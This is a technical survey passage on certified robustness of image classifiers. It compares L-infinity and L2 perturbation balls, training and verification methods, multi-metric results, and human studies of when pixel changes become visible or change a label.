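Melis and colleagues also penalise the sum of the absolute weights, as does De Palma. This penalty suits L-infinity because it reduces the row sums that make the intervals grow.

De Palma's comparison of a teacher with a second network trained from it shows that the interval loss made the network much easier to verify but no more resistant to attack. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the teacher withstood a strong set of attacks on 73.3% of test images and the second network on 70.7%. A verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified 1.2% of the first 500 images for the teacher and 64.4% for the second network.

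### Networks built from L-infinity distances

Zhang and colleagues take a different approach and replace the weighted sum in each neuron with a distance:

u(x) = ‖x − w‖∞ + b

By the triangle inequality, moving x by an L-infinity distance r changes this value by at most r. A layer also has Lipschitz constant 1, because the L-infinity size of the change in its output is the largest change in any single neuron. Stacking layers keeps the constant at 1, so the network has a certified radius of half its margin.

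The same design fails in L2. If each neuron measured an L2 distance, its output would still change by at most r, but 100 neurons could all change by r together, so the layer's output could change by 10r in L2. L-infinity avoids this problem because it counts only the largest change in any one neuron.

These networks are hard to train because the L-infinity distance depends only on the coordinate with the largest difference, so most weights receive no training signal at each step. Zhang and colleagues therefore start training with a smoother distance, the p-th root of the sum of p-th powers, and increase p from 8 to 1,000. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* shows that this undermines the original guarantee during training, because a smoothed layer with d inputs can have an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of d^(1/p). For a six-layer network with 5,120 neurons per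 layer and p = 8, the bound on the total constant is above 500, so a large margin early in training is weak evidence of robustness. With the same architecture, a loss that accounts for this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 33.3% to the 40.1% mentioned earlier.

The same paper proves that a two-layer network of this kind can certify every training image at radius r if images with different labels are always more than 2r apart. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or about 27/255. The network in the proof stores one training image in each hidden neuron and outputs the class of the nearest one, so the result does not guarantee accuracy on new images. By contrast, Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that interval arithmetic cannot perfectly certify any conventional network on a certain dataset of three points.

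### Certified accuracies in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the highest certified accuracies in recent comparisons by Melis and colleagues, De Palma, and Hu and colleagues. The MNIST result for L2 comes from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). CC-Dist is De Palma's training method, and SortNet is an older network with an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Dataset | L-infinity radius | Certified accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
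|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 94.0% (AD-CERT) | 1.25 | 92.0% (smoothing) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 65.1% (AD-CERT) | 36/255 | 81.7% (LipNeXt) |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40.4% (SortNet) | 108/255 | 55.8% (LipNeXt) |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 28.2% (AD-CERT) | 36/255 | 35.0% (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 14.1% (CC-Dist) | 36/255 | 41.2% (LipNeXt) |
| ImageNet | – | – | 1 | 22.4% (LipNeXt) |

Apart from the MNIST smoothing result, these certificates are deterministic. Smoothed classifiers can certify more images on ImageNet, but only with high probability.

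The L2 percentages are mostly higher, but this doesn't show that L2 robustness is easier to achieve, because neither ball contains the other. On CIFAR-10, changing every colour value by two brightness steps stays within the L-infinity radius of 2/255 but not the L2 radius of 36/255. Changing a single colour value by 36 steps does the reverse. A smaller radius in either column would raise that column's percentages.

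The experiments also differ in training data and image size. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results use extra training images from an image generator, while AD-CERT's do not. For one LipNeXt network, the extra images alone raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%. De Palma's ImageNet images are only 64 by 64 pixels. Even within L2, the network depends on the target radius. Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radii of 36/255 and 1, and these correctly classify 57.0% and 41.0% of unaltered images, respectively.

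The two methods can be compared fairly only when their certificates use the same metric. An L2 radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 guarantees an L-infinity radius of 1.95/255, so LipNeXt certifies at least 55.8% of images at that radius. AD-CERT certifies 65.1% at the slightly larger radius of 2/255, without the extra training images. Training directly for L-infinity is therefore the better choice for L-infinity robustness at this radius. Converted to L2, AD-CERT's certificates guarantee a radius of only 2/255, far below LipNeXt's 36/255.

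## Tests of whether robustness in one metric carries over to the other

A certificate in one metric also guarantees robustness in the other, but usually only within a small radius. On MNIST, an L2 certificate of radius 2 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.07. A network may still be robust far beyond the guaranteed radius, so researchers have made networks robust in one metric and then attacked or verified them in another. Many of these tests include L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. An L1 ball allows large changes to a few pixels, an L-infinity ball allows small changes to all of them, and an L2 ball is in between.

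### Sparse attacks on an L-infinity network

In 2017 the Madry Lab released an MNIST network trained on adversarial examples within an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and invited others to attack it within that radius. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, attacked the network without that limit. Their attack, EAD, minimises a mixture of L1 distance and squared L2 distance, which favours large changes to few pixels. They created the altered images using three undefended networks and tested them on the defended one. The table gives results for 1,000 test images, with distances averaged over the successful attacks. A higher confidence setting requires the undefended networks to be wrong by a larger margin.

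| Attack | Success rate | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 0.80 | 2.6 | 19 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 0.97 | 4.2 | 34 |
| Projected gradient descent, radius 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 13.3 | 271 |

The corners of the network's training box are at an L2 distance of 8.4 from the original image, about twice as far away as the average EAD image at confidence 30. The network can therefore resist some large L2 changes and fail on much smaller ones. The EAD images are outside the box, so they don't refute the Madry Lab's robustness claim. Sharma and Chen describe the changes as visually slight, but they didn't test this with viewers.

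Training on a larger box did not help. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with radii of 0.4 and above, its accuracy fell to about 11%, roughly what a network gets by predicting the same digit every time. At radii of 0.5 and above, this drop is unavoidable because every image's box contains the same uniform grey image. At 0.4, the training method presumably failed.

### Training against several attacks

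Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same MNIST architecture separately on L-infinity, L2 and L1 adversarial examples, then attacked each network in all three metrics. They also trained a network on all three kinds, using whichever was worst for each image. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 images after several attacks per metric. The last column counts an image as correct only if every attack in every metric failed.

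| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 2 | L1, 10 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0% | 8.5% | 12.4% | 0% |
| L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% | 6.8% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 71.8% | 68.0% | 0.4% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 0% |
| Worst of three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 56.0% | 62.6% | 52.4% |

At these radii, training for either L-infinity or L2 barely helped in the other. Robustness carried over much better between L2 and L1. A network that matched each single-metric network in its own metric could reach up to 71.8% in the last column, but the combined network reached 52.4%.

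The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Tramèr and Boneh tested L-infinity at 4/255 and L1 at 7.8, but not L2. The network trained for L1 was 66.2% accurate against L1 attacks and 53.4% against L-infinity attacks. The network trained for L-infinity was 71.0% accurate against L-infinity attacks and 16.4% against L1 attacks. The network trained for both reached 61.1% against both, compared with a possible maximum of 66.2%.

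The MNIST experiment also shows how a weak attack can make robustness appear to carry over. The L-infinity network had 78.1% accuracy under projected gradient descent in L2, compared with 74.7% for the L2 network. An attack that doesn't use gradients reduced the L-infinity network's accuracy to 14.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh found the reason in the network's first layer, which had learned thresholds of the form ReLU(α·(x − 0.3)). Most pixels in a digit image are black, and a change within the L-infinity box cannot push them above 0.3. An L2 attack can, but the threshold's gradient is zero until the pixel gets there, so it gives projected gradient descent no information about which pixels to brighten. The combined network learned the same thresholds. Some of its training against L1 and L2 therefore used attacks that failed because of the zero gradient rather than because the network was robust,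 which explains part of its low score.

### A task where the metrics conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, for some data, no classifier can be robust in both L-infinity and L1. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals the label most of the time. There are also many weak features, each equal to η·y plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. An attacker can make two changes:

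- Shift every weak feature by 2η against the label, so that they all look like features of the other class. This has an L-infinity size of 2η.
- Flip the sign of the strong feature. This has size 2 in L1.

After the first change, an example with label +1 has a strong feature typical of +1 and weak features typical of −1. After the second change, an example with label −1 has the same features. A classifier therefore gives both examples the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. Its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, which is no better than always answering +1.

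The same proof works for L2, because a change to a single feature has the same size in every metric. With 784 weak features and η = 1/7, robustness is achievable in either metric but not in both. A classifier that adds up the weak features is right 97.7% of the time even after the worst L2 change of length 2, but an L-infinity change of 0.29 makes it almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by that L-infinity change, but the L2 change always defeats it.

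Real images are much more complicated than this. The theorem makes a trade-off on real data plausible, but it doesn't establish how large the trade-off has to be.

### The convex hull of an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball

Suppose a classifier is robust in both an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial ℓp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculate how much robustness this implies for L2 and every other Lp distance between L1 and L-infinity. One of their cases uses an L1 radius of 1 and an L-infinity radius of 0.1 around an MNIST image.

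Simple inclusion gives an L2 radius of 0.1 from the L-infinity ball and only 0.036 from the L1 ball. Using both balls together helps slightly. An input outside both must change some pixel by more than 0.1 and change all pixels by more than 1 in total. The shortest way to do this is to change one pixel by 0.1 and spread the remaining 0.9 evenly over the other 783, which gives:

√(0.1² + 0.9²/783) ≈ 0.105

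If the classifier is linear, the guaranteed radius is three times as large, at 0.316. A linear classifier that is robust in both balls is also robust in their convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of a point in one ball and a point in the other.

For example, suppose one pixel changes by 0.2 and 100 others change by 0.02. The L-infinity distance is 0.2 and the L1 distance is 2.2, so the new image is outside both balls. But it is halfway between an image in the L1 ball and an image in the L-infinity ball. The first changes only the one pixel, by 0.3. The second changes that pixel by 0.1 and the 100 others by 0.04. The new image is therefore in the hull, at an L2 distance of 0.28.

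The figure of 0.316 follows from the dual norms. Let m be the margin at the centre and w the weights. The margin falls by at most the largest absolute weight in the L1 ball of radius 1, and by at most 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights in the L-infinity ball of radius 0.1. If the margin stays positive in both balls, the largest absolute weight is below m and the sum is below 10m. The sum of the squared weights is at most the product of these two quantities, so it is below 10m², and the L2 length of w is below √10 m. The L2 radius is m divided by this length, so it is above 1/√10, or about 0.316.

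For an L1 radius of ε₁ and an L-infinity radius of ε∞, the same steps give an L2 radius of √(ε₁·ε∞). Croce and Hein's exact formula gives the same radius when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number and a slightly larger one otherwise. The radius does not depend on the number of pixels, so the guarantee does not shrink for larger images.

A ReLU network is linear only within regions where no ReLU changes state, so Croce and Hein's guarantee requires both balls to lie inside one such region. Two separate certificates from an ordinary verifier do not show this. For a general network, they guarantee a radius of only 0.105, and the network could still misclassify the image in the example above.

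An experiment by Tramèr and Boneh suggests that trained networks may be close enough to linear for the hull to matter in practice. They attacked the combined CIFAR-10 network with mixtures of L1 and L-infinity changes, all of which are in the hull. Accuracy fell only from 61.1% to 58.0%, though a stronger attack might reduce it further.

*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) uses the same geometry to justify training on the two extreme metrics, L1 and L-infinity. According to the paper, the guarantee from the union of the L1 and L-infinity balls alone would fall short of the usual L2 radius of 0.5.

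### Certificates in several metrics

Croce and Hein also developed a training method, MMR-Universal, that pushes the boundaries of the linear region and the decision boundaries away from each training image in both L1 and L-infinity. They compared it with networks trained by an existing certified-training method for a single metric. The table shows results on 1,000 MNIST images. The attack limit is the number of images that survived several attacks.

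| Training | L-infinity 0.1, verified | L2 0.3, attack limit | L2 0.3, verified | L1 1, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified for L-infinity | 95.6% | 97.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Certified for L2 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 93.4% | 0% |
| MMR-Universal | 87.6% | 93.8% | 89.6% | 79.2% |

For the L-infinity network, attacks in the L2 ball failed on 97.2% of images, but the verifier certified none of them, which leaves their L2 robustness undecided. Croce and Hein had an exact method for L-infinity but only a relaxation for L1 and L2, so a newer L2 verifier might well certify some of these images.

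The L2 network was robust at a much larger L-infinity radius than its L2 robustness guarantees. The largest L-infinity ball that fits inside an L2 ball of radius 0.3 has a radius of 0.011, but the verifier certified 89.7% of images at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. Tramèr and Boneh's L2 network had almost no L-infinity robustness, but they tested it at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. Whether robustness carries over depends heavily on the radii and on how the network was trained.

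MMR-Universal certified 79.2% of images in all three balls at once, while both single-metric networks certified none. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) describes its method, CURE, as the first deterministic one of its kind, which seems to overlook this earlier result.

CURE extends interval-based training to L2 and L-infinity together. Its main version calculates an interval loss for each metric and trains on the larger. It also penalises differences between the two sets of bounds on images that it can already certify in one metric, and adds part of the update from ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii below, the penalty raised verified accuracy in all three balls from 16.8% to 23.6%, and adding the ordinary update raised it further to 26.3%.

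The next table gives verified accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The larger radii are 8/255 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 1 in L1. The smaller radii are 2/255 in L-infinity, 0.25 in L2 and 0.5 in L1.

| Radii | Training | Unaltered | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | L-infinity | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| Larger | L2 | 78.6% | 0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0% |
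| Larger | CURE | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| Smaller | L-infinity | 79.2% | 60.3% | 67.3% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Smaller | L2 | 82.1% | 5.8% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 5.8% |
| Smaller | CURE | 76.0% | 61.2% | 67.7% | 74.6% | 61.2% |

At the smaller radii, training for L-infinity alone did about as well as CURE, since the 0.9-point difference on 1,000 images could easily be chance. But on CIFAR-100, CURE raised verified accuracy in all three balls from 14.8% to 30.4% at the same radii.

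The figures for single-metric networks may be low partly because of the verifier. Jiang and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, and verifiers of this family have performed poorly on L2 balls in other experiments. The L-infinity network's 6.0% is therefore a lower bound on its L2 robustness. Likewise, the L2 network's 0% in L-infinity does not prove that every image has an adversarial example. Tramèr and Boneh's attacks found one for almost every image, but on a different network and dataset.

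The main finding from 2019 still holds in these newer experiments, where training for one metric often gives little robustness in another at larger radii. CURE certifies 70.5% of MNIST images in all three balls, which is hard to compare directly with the old score of 52.4%. Both results use an L-infinity radius of 0.3, but CURE's L2 radius is half of Tramèr and Boneh's and its L1 radius is a fifth of theirs.

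Training for both metrics also helped against some changes that neither the L2 nor the L-infinity ball was meant to describe. On MNIST, CURE certified 77.4% of images against changes to a 2 by 2 patch, compared with 68.9% for the L-infinity network and none for the L2 network.

### The cost of certifying two balls

A verifier can certify the union of two balls by certifying each one, so the total time is at most the sum of the two. It can stop early if the first ball contains an adversarial example, and it needs only one proof if one ball contains the other. The time added by the second ball depends on the method. Going by the timings of Weng and colleagues, adding L2 to L-infinity would less than double the time per image with the dual-norm formula, but multiply it by at least ten with an optimisation solver.

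Bound propagation could also handle both balls in one pass by using the larger of the two dual-norm terms at every step. The bounds would be looser than those from two separate passes, so the verifier would certify fewer images. But each proof would cover the convex hull of the two balls, because a linear function has the same minimum over the hull as over the balls themselves. In the MNIST example with radii 1 and 0.1, a proof would guarantee the L2 radius of 0.316 even if ReLUs change state inside the balls.

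The computation needed for training rises in a similar way. Tramèr and Boneh report that it grows linearly with the number of metrics in their method. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, one pass through the MNIST training data took 89 seconds for L-infinity, 82 for L2 and 153 for CURE. A faster version, which uses L-infinity for half of each batch and L2 for the rest, took 101 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, it certified 24.0% of images in all three balls, compared with 26.3% for the main version.

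## Human studies and label changes inside the ball

A robustness specification requires the network to give the same answer for every input in a ball, so that answer should be correct for all of them. For images, the correct answer depends on how people would classify them. A ball may exclude harmless changes, such as moving a digit one pixel sideways, which is a large change in both L2 and L-infinity. It may also include images that people would put in a different class.

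Most human studies test whether people can see any change, which is a stricter criterion than robustness requires. A grainy photograph of a cat looks different from a clean one, but its correct label is still "cat".

### When a change becomes visible

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks with a pixel p-norm, the family of distances that includes L1, L2 and L-infinity. Half of the 27 used a p-norm because other papers did. One fifth assumed, without evidence, that the p-norm matches human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

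Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested people in 2018 using small MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. According to Sen and colleagues, people could put two altered images in different categories even when both were equally far from the original in L2, in L-infinity or in L0, which counts the changed pixels. But the test depended on a chosen radius, and people notice changes to a normal-sized image well before they would categorise it differently.

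Sen and colleagues instead measured how strong a change must be before people can see it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to gradually strengthen a change until they could just see it. They did this for ten kinds of change per photograph. Eight altered a chosen set of pixels by equal amounts, and two followed the directions of adversarial attacks. The results cover the 42 of 68 online participants who passed all four attention checks.

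In the cat photograph, a change to an 8 by 12 pixel rectangle became visible at a median of 35 brightness steps, and a change to a 101 by 101 pixel square at 12 steps. If people judged by L-infinity distance, the two thresholds would be equal. The square has 106 times as many pixels, so if people judged by L2, its threshold would be about ten times lower (√106), but it was only about three times lower. People are more sensitive to changes that cover more pixels, but the effect is smaller than L2 implies. This helps explain why, of all the measures Sen and colleagues tried, the 3-norm (the cube root of the sum of the cubed changes) matched the results most closely.

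Even so, no p-norm fits all the results. In the cat photograph, participants noticed changes to 288 scattered red values at 62 steps, but noticed changes to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. At equal strength, these two changes have the same size under every p-norm. Colour also affected visibility. In the panda photograph, participants noticed changes to all three colours of 96 pixels at 31 steps, but noticed changes to the red values of 288 pixels only at 57.5.

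Three alternatives to p-norms also failed:

- Earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of brightness values into the other's.
- Structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.
- The distance between the outputs of a neural network's last hidden layer. The adversarial attacks had targeted this same network, so it is not surprising that they moved these outputs unusually far.

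The thresholds also give a rough idea of how visible the changes in an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 are. When every colour value of the macaw photograph moved towards mid-grey, the change became visible at a median of 8.5 steps, just outside the ball. For the square in the panda photograph, the median was 6 steps, so the ball includes changes that at least half of the participants noticed. Many participants never noticed a change of 128 steps to a single red value, although it is far outside the ball. Participants could go back to the original at any time, so someone who sees only the altered image would probably notice less.

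### Ratings of adversarial images

L2 does much better when every change is adversarial noise. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 photographs. In a laboratory, 18 viewers compared each of the 360 altered images with its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

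Fezza and colleagues then compared the average ratings with L0, L2, L-infinity and fifteen measures from image-quality research. L2 had a rank correlation of 0.958 with the ratings, where 1 means that a measure ranks the images in the same order as the viewers. L-infinity had the lowest correlation of all the measures, at 0.645. Of the fifteen image-quality measures, only most apparent distortion did better than L2, at 0.973. Peak signal-to-noise ratio tied with L2, as expected, because for images of the same size it is calculated from the L2 distance.

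Fezza and colleagues conclude that Lp norms are unsuitable and that image-quality measures should replace them. Their results support this for L-infinity but hardly for L2. L2's linear correlation was 0.914, lower than that of several other measures. But peak signal-to-noise ratio, which uses the same information, reached 0.962, so L2's lower figure must come from its scale and the curve the researchers fitted to it.

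L-infinity probably did badly because it ignores how many pixels change, and the attacks differed in how many they changed. The study included no shifts, rotations or local patches, so it shows only that L2 ranks this kind of noise well. L2 was much less reliable in the experiment by Sen and colleagues, where the changes were more varied.

### Distances computed by a neural network

One way to handle more kinds of change is to compare images after a neural network has processed them. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through an image classifier, normalises the layer outputs and takes the L2 distance between them. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) tested LPIPS on seven attacks, including some that recolour or bend the image. Online participants saw two images for one second each and decided whether they were the same,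 giving about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs.

LPIPS based on the AlexNet network had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network. The 0.94 correlation was calculated from averages for each attack and strength, so LPIPS may be much less accurate for an individual pair of images.

The study also allows a fairer comparison of L2 and L-infinity, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose attack radii that were about equally visible to people. The table shows the accuracy of networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks (L-infinity, L2, recolouring, bending and image compression).

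| Training | Unaltered | L-infinity attacks | L2 attacks | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 32.5% |

Training for L2 gave considerable robustness to L-infinity attacks, but training for L-infinity gave almost none to L2 attacks. This is evidence for using L2 when the goal is to resist attacks that people can barely see, though it comes from one dataset, and the robustness was tested with attacks rather than proved.

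LPIPS training gave the best protection against the five attacks together, although it used none of them. But verifying a network over an LPIPS ball would be very hard. The ball is not convex, and its definition includes a second neural network, AlexNet, which the verifier would also have to analyse.

Learned distances can also be attacked. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of images, each containing a reference and two distorted versions, where all the viewers had agreed on which version was closer to the reference. Ghildyal and Liu then altered the closer version slightly to see whether a distance would now rank it as the more distant one. One attack changed each colour value by at most about four brightness steps, and another changed a single pixel. The last two columns of the table show how many of each measure's correct judgements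 the attacks reversed.

| Measure | Agreed with viewers | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched people's judgments more often than L2 but was much easier to fool with small changes to an image. An LPIPS ball can therefore leave out an image that looks the same as one inside it. This weakness may be avoidable, since DISTS, another learned distance, was almost as accurate as LPIPS and withstood such changes slightly better than L2. Ghildyal and Liu checked themselves that the changes were hard to see, but did not run a new viewer study.

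An attack can use human judgments of similarity instead of a distance formula. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) describes an attack that repeatedly shows a person several misclassified images and asks which look closest to the original. It was tested on MNIST networks trained for L-infinity robustness. For a training radius of 0.1, a simple attack within that radius succeeded 10% of the time, while the human-guided attack succeeded 73.3% of the time. The human-guided attack could leave the ball, so this result does not contradict the networks' L-infinity robustness, but it shows that the ball left out many images that people could still classify correctly. The method cannot produce a certificate because nobody can inspect every image in a continuous set.

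### When the correct label changes

Suppose a ball around a handwritten 4 contains an image that people read as a 9. A network that classifies both images correctly is not robust in this ball, and a verifier would report its correct answer on the 9 as a counterexample. If a verifier certifies the ball, it has proved that the network classifies the 9 as a 4. Training for robustness at this radius would train the network to make this error.

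In the opinion piece *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) points out that removing a few important edges from an image can change what people see while the Lp distance stays small. He also discusses an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which visible changes designed to fool several networks also misled people who saw the images only briefly. The effect was small, and some later studies have reached different conclusions about how similarly people and networks interpret adversarial images.

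On MNIST, a bar 4 pixels wide and 2 pixels tall could close the open top of a white 4 and make it a 9. The radius of the ball limits how bright this bar can be. An L-infinity ball of radius ε allows a brightness of ε and also lets the original strokes fade to 1 − ε. An L2 ball of radius r allows a brightness of r/√8 if nothing else changes.

| Ball | Brightness of the new bar | Brightness of the original strokes |
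|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| L2, 0.3 | 0.11 | 1 |
| L2, 1.25 | 0.44 | 1 |
| L2, 2 | 0.71 | 1 |

At the smallest radius in each metric, the bar is so faint that most people would presumably still read a 4. At an L-infinity radius of 0.4 or an L2 radius of 2, the bar is about 70% as bright as the rest of the digit, and many people would probably read a 9. The intermediate radii are harder to judge without asking viewers. Researchers have reported robustness at several of these radii, including L-infinity 0.3 and L2 radii of 1.25 and 2.

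Low contrast can cause the same problem at much smaller radii. A distant pedestrian at night might cover 50 pixels and differ from the background by 8 brightness steps in each colour. Replacing the pedestrian with background is an L-infinity change of 8/255 and an L2 change of 0.38. An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 and an L2 ball of radius 0.5 would both contain the image of the empty road, so a certificate for either ball would prove that the network reports a pedestrian there.

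To find out whether a radius is too large, researchers have to construct images that are meant to change the label and ask people to classify them. Checking that the images in a dataset are far apart is not enough. CIFAR-10 images with different labels are more than 0.21 apart in L-infinity, but a dataset contains only a tiny fraction of possible images and may not include the faint 9 or the empty road. Showing people random images from the ball is not enough either, because nearly all of those look like the original with noise added.

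### Certificates and new images

A ball small enough to avoid label changes may contain hardly any natural images apart from its centre. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the L-infinity distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. For each digit, even the closest pair was much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. Certified balls around the training images therefore covered none of the test images.

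Geng and colleagues propose a specification based on the network's neurons. For the digit 1, they list the neurons that are active on at least 99% of the training images of a 1 and those inactive on at least 99%. An input follows this activation pattern if every listed neuron is in the expected state. They then used the verifier Marabou to prove that the network classifies every possible input that follows the pattern as a 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow it, and no test image of another digit does.

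The 99% threshold affects both how many images the pattern covers and whether the proof succeeds. If the pattern lists only neurons that behave the same way on all training images of a 1, it covers 1,124 of the test images, but the proof fails. Marabou could rule out only two of the nine rival digits, even with the inputs also limited to an L-infinity ball of radius 0.2. With a threshold of 95%, the pattern covers only 456 images.

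Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with L-infinity balls. They took seven MNIST images that had known adversarial examples and required robustness only for inputs in the ball that followed the pattern for the correct digit. Marabou could then certify all seven images at a radius of 0.05 and six at 0.3. This was because the new specification left out the adversarial examples, which did not follow the pattern, and not because the network had become more robust.

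An activation pattern covers far more unseen images than a norm ball, but it is less closely connected to what people see. The proof for digit 1 shows that the network will classify any input with the activation pattern typical of a 1 as a 1. It does not show that the input looks like a 1, and a meaningless image might also fit the pattern. A norm ball, by contrast, is centred on an image that a person has labelled, and its boundary does not depend on the network.

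### Are norm-ball certificates still worthwhile?

Borji thinks the focus on small, bounded changes has made the problem artificial. An attacker can put a visible sticker on a traffic sign when nobody is watching, so there is little reason to consider only invisible changes. He would count any input as adversarial, including a rotated, scaled or blurred image, if its true class is unchanged and the network misclassifies it.

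This definition is closer to what users want, but verifiers cannot use it directly because no formula gives the true class. Borji suggests that human experts could determine it, but they can only label a finite number of images. A norm ball replaces their judgement with an inequality that a computer can check for infinitely many inputs.

The best defence of small balls is that robustness within them is necessary, though not sufficient. If every image in a ball has the same true class, a network that changes its answer there must misclassify at least one of them, and it would also fail under Borji's definition. A certificate rules out this kind of error everywhere in the ball.

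Certificates can also be useful for unseen images, despite the result that balls around training images cover none of them. A user can certify a ball around each new input as it arrives. Suppose an attacker has changed an unknown original image by at most ε, and the verifier certifies the ball of radius ε around the altered version. That ball contains the original, so the attack did not change the network's answer. The certificate does not prove that the answer is correct, and certifying each input is practical only if certification is fast, as it is for Lipschitz networks.

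If the radius is large enough that a ball contains images with different true classes, a certificate for that ball is no longer evidence of a good network. Comparing networks by verified accuracy at such a radius would favour those that give images from different classes the same label. This can happen in either metric, so researchers who report results at a large radius should first check with human viewers that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball.

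## What verification projects specify, and the reasons they give

Researchers give three kinds of reason for their choice of metric: the ball contains the changes that matter in the application, their software can handle the ball, or earlier papers used the same metric. The last two reasons matter to researchers, but they do not make a proof more useful to someone who relies on the network.

### From L2 to L-infinity

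Szegedy and colleagues measured changes in L2 when they reported adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the 2013 method, which minimises a weighted sum of the squared L2 distance from the original image and a loss that falls as the network moves towards the attacker's chosen class. The method tries different weights to find the smallest change that works. Squared L2 distance is smooth, which suits this kind of optimisation. L-infinity distance is harder to optimise because its gradient involves only the pixel that has changed most.

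A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for using L-infinity. Image files lose any detail finer than one brightness step, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer when each pixel value changes by less than one step. These changes form an L-infinity ball of radius 1/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues also used L-infinity to explain why adversarial examples exist. Tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a weighted sum while their L-infinity size stays small. The same reasoning led to an attack called the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. L2 has an equally fast attack, which moves the image along the gradient itself, so speed alone was not a reason to prefer L-infinity.

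Carlini and Wagner built attacks for L2, L-infinity and L0 (the number of changed pixels). They write that no metric perfectly measures what people see as similar, and they "pass no judgement" on which is best. They chose these three for comparability. Most earlier work had used one of them, and the developers of defensive distillation, a defence Carlini and Wagner wanted to break, had argued for its security in two of the three.

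### How far the precision argument reaches

If a file rounds each value to the nearest of 256 levels, changing a stored image by less than half a step per value has no effect once the image is saved again. The precision argument therefore strictly supports a radius of just under 0.5/255. A radius of 1/255 is also reasonable, because a value near a rounding threshold can come out one step higher or lower in a second photograph of the same scene. The file preserves larger differences, so limited precision doesn't justify ignoring them.

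For rounding errors, the L-infinity ball is the better choice, because rounding affects each value separately and all the values can be off at once. At ImageNet size, an L2 ball needs a radius of about 1.5 to include every image with such errors. That radius also allows two of a black pixel's three colour channels to change from zero to their maximum.

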